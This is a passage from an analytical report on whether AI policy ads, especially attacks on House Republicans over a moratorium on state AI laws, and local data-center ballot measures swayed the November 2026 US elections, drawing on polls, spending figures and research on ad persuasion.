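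Blue Rose Research's ranking, which had AI 29th but rising fast, remains the best from before the election. A few days after the May 2025 vote, Navigator Research asked 1,500 likely voters in competitive House districts for their top priorities in its *Congressional Battleground Poll* (2025). Threats to democracy and the cost of living were among the most common answers. The list they chose from does not appear to have included AI, so the poll could not have detected concern about it. The poll does show how far AI was from the center of congressional politics when the four Republicans voted.

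It is unclear where AI ranked in the exit polls of November 3, 2026. Exit polls usually give voters a short list of issues, which may not have included AI.

Workbench found that candidates' AI positions "matter" to most voters, but this does not show how voters rank AI against other issues. People asked about one serious issue at a time tend to say that it matters, because saying so commits them to nothing and saying otherwise sounds careless. A majority would probably say the same of highways or veterans' care. Demand Progress asked more specifically whether a member's support for blocking state AI laws would change the respondent's vote, but this question has much the same weakness. Many people who say they would be less likely to vote for a candidate were never going to vote for that candidate, and others will forget the issue by election day.

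On the other side of the debate, 69 percent of voters in TechNet's survey were concerned that adversaries such as China could be winning the AI race. In an AP-NORC poll, somewhat fewer than half of adults said competing with China should be an extremely or very important goal in the government's approach to AI. About eight in ten said the same of keeping AI under human control and of protecting workers.

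The Institute for Family Studies wrote that Americans had been unaware of the moratorium when the House passed it, so many respondents were reacting to a policy that the interviewer had just described to them. Their opposition to preemption shows how people are likely to respond to an ad that tells them about the vote, but not that people were already angry about it.

A small number of switched votes can still matter in a close district. If a district split evenly between Trump and Harris in 2024, and 43 percent of its Trump voters opposed blocking state laws, as in the institute's November poll, those voters would make up about 21 percent of the electorate. If one in twenty of them switched to the Democrat over this issue, the margin would move by about two points, more than Bresnahan's 1.6-point win in 2024. If one in a hundred switched, it would move by less than half a point. Neither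 opinion polls nor the sponsors' confidence in their message can establish which rate is closer to the truth.

Democratic campaigns acted as if the broader subject of tech accountability won votes. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with paid ads on "tech accountability," compared with only two ads that mentioned Big Tech from 2020 to 2024. It argued that campaigns test messages before spending heavily on them, so this one must have tested well.

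That is reasonable evidence that consultants thought the theme was useful, but weak evidence about preemption. Tech Oversight itself says the most common ads linked technology companies and data centers to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. One of its examples tied Nevada's governor, Joe Lombardo, to Trump's billionaire donors, including Elon Musk. The estimated $60 million in spending also averages roughly $440,000 per race, which is small for a competitive statewide contest. Campaigns also copy one another, so the 136 races can't be treated as independent tests.

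In July, Axios wrote that primary candidates were "not definitively winning or losing on the AI issue alone so far."

### The data center ballot measures

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers and voted against the centers in 40 of them. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the count two days later. Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven.

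The measures varied widely. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, lists four Ohio communities that banned data centers using more than 25 megawatts and five that banned them outright. One Wisconsin community will require voters' approval for any development costing more than $450 million. Some questions in Illinois and one in New Jersey were only advisory, so the results do not bind officials.

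The only exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review requirements for industrial developments, including data centers. The measure also covered other industries, so its defeat does not show that voters there wanted a data center.

Voters' reasons were mostly local and practical. Trapnell mentions water and electricity demand, noise, land use and pressure on the power grid. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, adds a wish for local control, and Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, stresses utility costs and pollution.

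In Texas, Democratic candidates attacked the state's sales tax exemption for data centers, which the research group Good Jobs First projected would cost about $3.3 billion. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that, according to an organizer in El Paso, rural voters compared the tax breaks with the closing of their schools. Voters can share these complaints without having an opinion about chatbots or about which level of government should regulate them.

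The results are strong evidence of how people feel about data centers in the places that voted, but weaker evidence about the country, because measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organized. In Ohio, at least, a statewide poll suggests that opposition was more widespread. Trapnell notes that Bowling Green State University found in October that 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data center construction.

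Opposition to data centers is only indirectly linked to opposition to preemption. The House moratorium would probably have left zoning and water rules alone, so a voter could consistently support both a local ban on data centers and a national AI standard. Both issues involve distrust of the industry and a dislike of outsiders overruling a community. Someone who wants the town to decide about a data center may well want the state to decide about chatbots, but nobody voted on that question on November 3.

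How much voters care about an issue also matters less in a ballot measure, because they don't have to choose between the issue and their party. A Republican in Ohio could vote to ban data centers and still vote for every Republican on the same ballot. In a House race, that voter would have had to give up their preferred party to punish a vote on AI.

The measures cast some doubt on the Workbench finding that blocking state rules worried voters more than data centers did. Residents in dozens of communities cared enough about data centers to put them to a vote. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown also made data centers central to his Senate campaign and called Husted "the face of data centers." People may dislike preemption more when a pollster describes it to them, but they can see a data center from the road and don't need an ad to learn about it.

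## Whether the ads changed any result

All four House Republicans whom Tomorrow Together attacked lost their seats on November 3, 2026. The ads very probably did not decide any race. Democrats gained at least 45 House seats, and most of the Republicans they defeated were in districts where the group bought no House ads. The known margins were also several times larger than research suggests $1 million of late advertising can produce.

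### The results

The table shows the swing in each seat, which is the percentage-point change in the margin between the two parties from one election to the next.

| District | Defeated Republican | Democratic winner | Republican margin in 2024 | Democratic margin in 2026 | Swing to Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin 3 | Derrick Van Orden | Rebecca Cooke | 2.7 | 6.6 | 9.3 |
| Arizona 6 | Juan Ciscomani | JoAnna Mendoza | 2.5 | About 8 | About 10.5 |
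| Pennsylvania 8 | Rob Bresnahan | Paige Cognetti | 1.6 | Democratic win | More than 1.6 |
| Michigan 7 | Tom Barrett | William Lawrence | 3.7 | 3.3 | 7.0 |

Cooke beat Van Orden by 21,869 votes out of 330,366. In Arizona, Mendoza had 53 percent and led by about eight points when the race was called on November 5, according to Singer (2026), *Democrat JoAnna Mendoza wins CD6, unseating incumbent Juan Ciscomani*. Arizona counts many ballots after election day, so her final margin may have been somewhat different.

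Barrett lost his seat fairly narrowly, with 47.7 percent to Lawrence's 51 percent in state figures from the day after the election (Ellis 2026, *Most expensive House race, most doors knocked*). Michigan certified its results on November 23 and had received no recount petitions by that afternoon, two days before the deadline (Jackson 2026, *Michigan certifies November election results after record-breaking turnout*).

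The four seats did not determine control of the House. Democrats won at least 260 seats and needed 218 for a majority. If all four Republicans had kept their seats, Democrats would still have had at least 256.

Tomorrow Together's $2.5 million of Senate ads is even harder to connect to a result. Gold reported the purchase only 11 days before the election, when early voting in Ohio was well under way and other outside groups were spending far more there.

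### The national Democratic wave

Democrats won the national House vote 56.3 to 42.1 percent after losing it by 2.6 points in 2024, a swing of almost 17 points. The swings in Wisconsin's 3rd, Arizona's 6th and Michigan's 7th were much smaller. If the ads had a large effect, these districts should have moved more than the country did, other things being equal.

The national figure somewhat exaggerates the change in voters' opinions because it includes districts where one party had no candidate. In Wisconsin's 2nd district, for example, Democrat Mark Pocan won 70 percent of the vote against a Republican in 2024 and nearly 98 percent without one in 2026. Both parties had also campaigned hard in the four targeted seats in 2024, so Democrats had fewer easy votes left to gain there than in districts they had neglected.

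A count of defeats avoids both problems. Democrats beat 35 Republican voting members of the House, and 31 of them represented districts outside Tomorrow Together's House campaign. One was Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania, who had won by 12.8 points in 2024. His defeat required a larger swing than any of the three measured in the targeted seats. Fitzpatrick had long outperformed his party, which left more room for a swing against him, but his loss shows that a seat could swing that far in 2026 without these ads.

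Van Orden was already at risk of losing when the ad campaign began. Decision Desk HQ, an election forecaster, rated his seat a likely Democratic gain on October 8, five days before Politico reported on the ads. Cooke had led 50 to 46 percent in two polls by Democratic firms in May and June. Those leads were within the margins of error, and partisan polls deserve some suspicion, but the final result was fairly close to both polls.

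Two Wisconsin political scientists explained the result without mentioning AI. Anthony Chergosky of the University of Wisconsin–La Crosse pointed to the usual midterm losses of the president's party, Trump's approval rating of about 37 percent and the name recognition Cooke had gained in two earlier campaigns. His retired colleague Joseph Heim said voters saw Van Orden as too far right and Cooke as moderate. Both spoke to The Badger Project for *Cooke flips western Wisconsin House seat on 3rd attempt* (2026). These are informed judgments, and neither man had measured the effect of any ad, but the factors they named were present before October 13 and were large enough to explain the result.

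### Other issues and other money

Voters in the four districts had many reasons to vote against the incumbents. Democrats attacked all four over the Medicaid cuts in the budget bill that also contained the AI moratorium. A voter could therefore have punished Van Orden for his May 2025 vote without knowing that the bill had anything to do with AI.

Bresnahan faced a more personal attack over his stock trading. He had called for a ban on stock trading by members of Congress when he first ran, then reported hundreds of trades after taking office. This attack was easier to explain than one about the moratorium because it concerned his own conduct and money. Tomorrow Together's slogan about "lining their pockets" may have reminded some viewers of the trades, in which case an AI ad would have worked partly by reinforcing an attack unrelated to AI.

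After her victory, Cooke spoke about the cost of living, addressing people who were struggling to pay rent or a mortgage, had medical debt or feared having to sell a farm. Her image as a moderate who worked as a waitress was also quite different from Tomorrow Together's warnings about chatbots and "the end of the world."

The strongest case that AI mattered is in Michigan, though mainly because of data centers. Lawrence told reporters that the issue "erupted" during the race and that he had made it a central part of his campaign. Developers had proposed data centers in downtown Lansing and in Mason, and another proposal surfaced in Delhi Township a week before the election. Lawrence said he could respond to residents because he had refused corporate PAC money from technology companies.

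But the moratorium would probably have left local governments' power over data centers intact, so Lawrence's success with that issue is weak evidence that an ad about blocking state AI laws worked. Michigan's 7th also had the smallest swing of the three measured seats, which may be because of the candidates. Lawrence had previously called himself a democratic socialist, and Barrett had voted against letting Trump wage war on Iran without congressional approval, according to the Associated Press' *Democrat William Lawrence wins election to U.S. House* (2026). Both could have helped Barrett with moderate voters, regardless of the AI ads.

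Lawrence credited his volunteers. He told Ellis that more than 1,000 of them had knocked on 250,000 doors in the general election, on top of 100,000 in the primary. Winning candidates usually credit their own methods and rarely know which methods worked.

Tomorrow Together was also a small spender in these races. Spending in Wisconsin's 3rd district exceeded $31.6 million, and the group's share was about 3 percent, or $1 million, if it divided its $4 million evenly among the four races. Cooke's campaign had spent $12.2 million by October 14, and Van Orden's $8.5 million. Much of the group's airtime would have come in the last three weeks, when viewers were already seeing many ads from both sides.

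The Michigan race may have been even more expensive. Lawrence called it the costliest House race in the country and said his opponents had spent more against him than against any other House candidate. Barrett said no Republican in Congress had faced more spending than he had. Both had reason to exaggerate, since one was explaining a narrow win and the other a loss, but they agreed the sums were exceptional. An extra $1 million usually matters less in such a race than in one where voters have seen few ads.

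### Research on how far ads persuade

Researchers have found that ads and other campaign contact usually change very few votes in general elections. The lowest estimate comes from Kalla and Broockman's *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018). They combined 40 field experiments, in which researchers randomly choose which voters a campaign contacts and compare them with the rest. The average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero, both in those experiments and in nine new ones that Kalla and Broockman ran.

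Most of those experiments tested visits, phone calls and mail, and only a few tested television or online ads. The result therefore applies more directly to Lawrence's door-knocking than to Tomorrow Together's ads. It also concerns whom people vote for, not whether they vote, so door-knocking can still help a candidate by getting supporters to the polls.

Kalla and Broockman found two exceptions, one of them encouraging for Tomorrow Together. Campaigns sometimes persuaded people when a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the campaign invested heavily in finding the voters who would care. In Oregon's 2008 Senate race, an abortion-rights group identified voters who supported abortion rights and told them that the Republican incumbent did not.

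The moratorium was unpopular and little known, so it meets the first half of that condition. But it is unclear whether Tomorrow Together did the expensive work of finding persuadable individuals. Its district polls could help it choose a message but could not identify which households outside the sample would respond to it.

The second exception is less useful because the effect faded. Researchers who measured opinions immediately found that campaigns could shift them long before an election, but the shift didn't last. Gerber and colleagues (2011) found the same pattern with television in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* They randomly varied where and when Governor Rick Perry of Texas advertised early in his 2006 campaign. Support for him rose noticeably where the ads ran, but the gain had largely disappeared within about a week. Tomorrow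 Together's late start was therefore partly an advantage, since the effects of its last ads had little time to wear off. The effects of its earlier ads could have faded before election day among people who had not yet voted.

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested ads more directly in *The Small Effects of Political Advertising Are Small Regardless of Context, Message, Sender, or Receiver*. Over 29 weeks of the 2016 presidential campaign, they ran 59 experiments with 49 ads and about 34,000 people. Each person watched either campaign ads or an unrelated commercial and then answered questions. On average, an ad moved a candidate's rating by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved vote choice by about 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero.

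These effects were small for both positive and negative ads, and among Democrats, Republicans and independents. That is evidence against the idea that a new subject such as AI would make an ad far more powerful. However, nearly everyone already had a firm opinion of Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton in 2016, and far fewer people have one of their member of Congress.

Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022) found that television ads had much larger effects in races for Congress, governor and lower state offices than in presidential races. In *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, they studied races from 2000 to 2018 and compared how counties' votes changed as one side gained or lost an advertising advantage. They also compared neighboring counties on opposite sides of a television market's border, where similar voters see different amounts of advertising. The ads worked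 mainly by changing people's choices, not by bringing more supporters out to vote.

This is the best support in the research for spending $1 million on a House race. But the effect in the study depended on one side's advantage over the other, and $1 million changes that balance only slightly in a district with tens of millions of dollars on both sides.

*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt et al., 2024) analyzed 146 experiments that American campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020, covering 617 ads and more than 500,000 people. Some ads were meaningfully more persuasive than others, but common theories about what makes an ad work were poor at predicting which ones. Tomorrow Together may have had an unusually good ad, but the founders' confidence in it would not be enough to show that.

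The same study limits the force of Tech Oversight's argument that tech accountability must have tested well because so many campaigns used it. A message that tests better than the alternatives may still change few votes if all the ads tested are weak.

Tomorrow Together does not appear to have published an evaluation of its ads, and it is unclear whether anyone in 2026 ran a public randomized test of messages about state AI laws. The group's research project for 2028 could include such a test.

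### An illustration of what $1 million could do

A worked example shows how far a plausible effect of the ads falls short of the margins in these races. The numbers are illustrative, not an estimate of what Tomorrow Together achieved.

Suppose $1 million of ads moves the margin by half a percentage point, or 2,000 votes, in a district with 400,000 voters. A person who switches from the Republican to the Democrat changes the margin by two votes, because one side loses a vote and the other gains it. So the ads would need to persuade 1,000 people, at $1,000 each.

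A six-point loss in the same district is a margin of 24,000 votes. To turn that into a win, the ads would have to persuade 12,000 people, 12 times the assumed effect. A campaign could not reliably persuade that many people by spending $12 million, because additional ads tend to reach people who have already seen the message or made up their minds.

In Wisconsin, Cooke won by 21,869 votes. The ads would have decided the race only if they got about 10,900 people, or one in every 30 who voted, to switch to her.

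Barrett lost by 3.3 points, the narrowest of the three known margins. If every voter in the district responded like the average person in the experiments by Coppock and colleagues, Lawrence would gain 0.7 points and Barrett would lose 0.7, moving the margin by 1.4 points, less than half of Barrett's deficit. The real effect would probably be smaller, because many voters would never see the ads and others would see them alongside Republican replies.

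Half a point can still decide an election. In 2024 Mariannette Miller-Meeks, an Iowa Republican, kept her House seat by 799 votes, about 0.2 points. A donor who spreads money over many close races may have a reasonable chance of changing one result, even if the ads have only a small effect. Tomorrow Together sensibly chose seats that had been close in 2024, but the national wave made the margins in at least three of them too wide for a small effect to change the result.

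### Comparison with seats without the ads

Seven other House Republicans who had won by less than four points in 2024 ran again in the same districts, and Tomorrow Together's House campaign targeted none of them.

| Group | Incumbents | Lost | Kept their seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets of the House ads | 4 | Van Orden, Ciscomani, Bresnahan, Barrett | None |
| Other close winners from 2024 | 7 | Miller-Meeks and Zach Nunn (Iowa), Gabe Evans (Colorado), Ryan Mackenzie and Scott Perry (Pennsylvania), Jen Kiggans (Virginia) | Nick Begich (Alaska) |

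All four incumbents the ads targeted lost, as did six of the seven they did not target. This difference is almost no evidence that the ads changed a result. If the ads had no effect and exactly one of the 11 incumbents was going to win, there would still be a 64 percent chance (7 in 11) that the winner would be one of the seven not targeted.

The closest comparison is in Pennsylvania, where Mackenzie, Perry and Bresnahan had all won by less than two points in 2024 and all lost in 2026. Only Bresnahan had faced the House ads.

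Tomorrow Together did not target Bryan Steil, a Republican from southeastern Wisconsin who voted for the same budget bill as Van Orden. Steil's 1st district swung to the Democrats by 14.1 points, more than the 9.3 points in Van Orden's. Steil, whom the main forecasters had slightly favored, lost to Mitchell Berman, a nurse who had never held office.

Scott Fitzgerald's 5th district, in the Milwaukee suburbs, swung by 10.8 points, though he kept his seat easily. His opponent, Andrew Beck, had raised only $6,320 by the end of March, yet the district swung more than one where the Democrat spent over $12 million.

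The comparison shows that the swing in Wisconsin's 3rd was not unusually large and so needs no special explanation, but it does not show that the ads there backfired. Cooke had already run a strong campaign in the district in 2024, which left her less room to improve than Berman or Beck had. Van Orden also had millions of dollars of help from groups funded by Elon Musk, and without the Democratic ads he might have lost by less or even won.

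A more careful comparison of average swings would have the same problem. Suppose that, apart from any effect of the ads, swings in similar districts typically differ from their average by about three points (the standard deviation). Comparing four targeted seats with seven others would then give a margin of error of roughly four points, about eight times the half-point effect in the illustration. Detecting half a point reliably would take more than 500 districts in each group, and the House has only 435 seats.

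Tech Oversight counted many races with ads on tech accountability, so the seats without Tomorrow Together's ads may also have had similar ads from someone else. Comparing seats could therefore show, at best, the effect of Tomorrow Together's money, not the effect of AI as an issue.

Results also varied among the races in that count. One ad linked Arizona Republican Eli Crane to Jeff Bezos and "data center handouts," but Crane kept his seat. In North Carolina's 1st district, an ad attacked Republican Laurie Buckhout over support from an AI super PAC, and she lost to the Democratic incumbent, Don Davis. Neither result is much evidence of the ads' effect, for the same reasons that apply to the four incumbents.

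The founders got the election result they wanted, but the result alone doesn't show how much the ads contributed. Tomorrow Together could have learned more by withholding its ads from some places at random. A group can show streaming and online ads in some postal codes and not others, then compare the votes in nearby precincts and survey people in both areas. Flaherty called the purchase an experiment, but no account of it mentions a comparison group.

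### Assessments after the election

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). In its largest spending on a competitive race that fall, Leading the Future spent $4.8 million through two of its super PACs to support Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline."

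A few days before the election, The Intercept's count implied that the two AI networks had spent roughly $3 million in total on competitive general election races. The $4.8 million is more than that, so either the money arrived late or The Intercept did not treat South Carolina as competitive. Either way, Tomorrow Together's House ads were a smaller share of AI money in close races than the count suggested.

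The claim that the industry suffered a crushing blow is right about its poor record but goes too far if it means that voters rejected its position on AI. As Stan notes, Fortune looked at the closest races and found that most Republicans backed by either side lost, so those supported by Public First did badly too. This fits a bad year for Republicans much better than a judgment on AI rules. If AI policy had been decisive, Republicans who favored safeguards should have done noticeably better than those with industry money.

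WIRED concluded that Leading the Future had not really affected the midterms. The network spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million left. Spending on safe seats can earn a future member's gratitude, but those candidates would have won anyway, so a group's winning percentage is a nearly useless measure of its influence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

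The industry's opponents could not show that their money worked either. Public First spent roughly $15 million supporting Alex Bores in his New York primary, almost twice what Leading the Future spent against him, and he lost. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry defeated the candidate it feared most but did not get one who opposed regulation.

AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White. That average of almost $1.2 million per seat is similar to the $1 million Tomorrow Together would have spent against each of the four Republicans if it split its money evenly. The average is misleading, though, because more than a quarter of the $79 million went to the New York primary.

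Transformer, a publication about AI policy, was more cautious in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026). It judged that AI had not decided many votes outside some local races and ballot measures, although groups favoring safety had done well and industry groups poorly. This is the most convincing of these assessments because it fits both the strong votes against data centers, where people voted on the issue directly, and the House results, which a national swing mostly explains.

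All three candidates that Guardrails Alliance opposed in October lost, so it could claim a perfect record, as Tomorrow Together could in the House. The defeats of Aaron Flint in Montana and Jay Feely in Arizona are easy to explain, because both were Republicans in competitive districts in a Democratic year.

The national wave cannot explain Jimmy Gomez's defeat in Los Angeles, because he lost to a fellow Democrat, Angela Gonzales-Torres. Voters could reject him without changing parties, so the industry's support for him may have counted for more. But Mike Thompson, another California Democrat, also lost to a member of his own party that day, and seven Democratic incumbents had already lost their primaries. Many Democratic voters wanted new representatives in 2026, and Gomez might have lost without any ads about AI.
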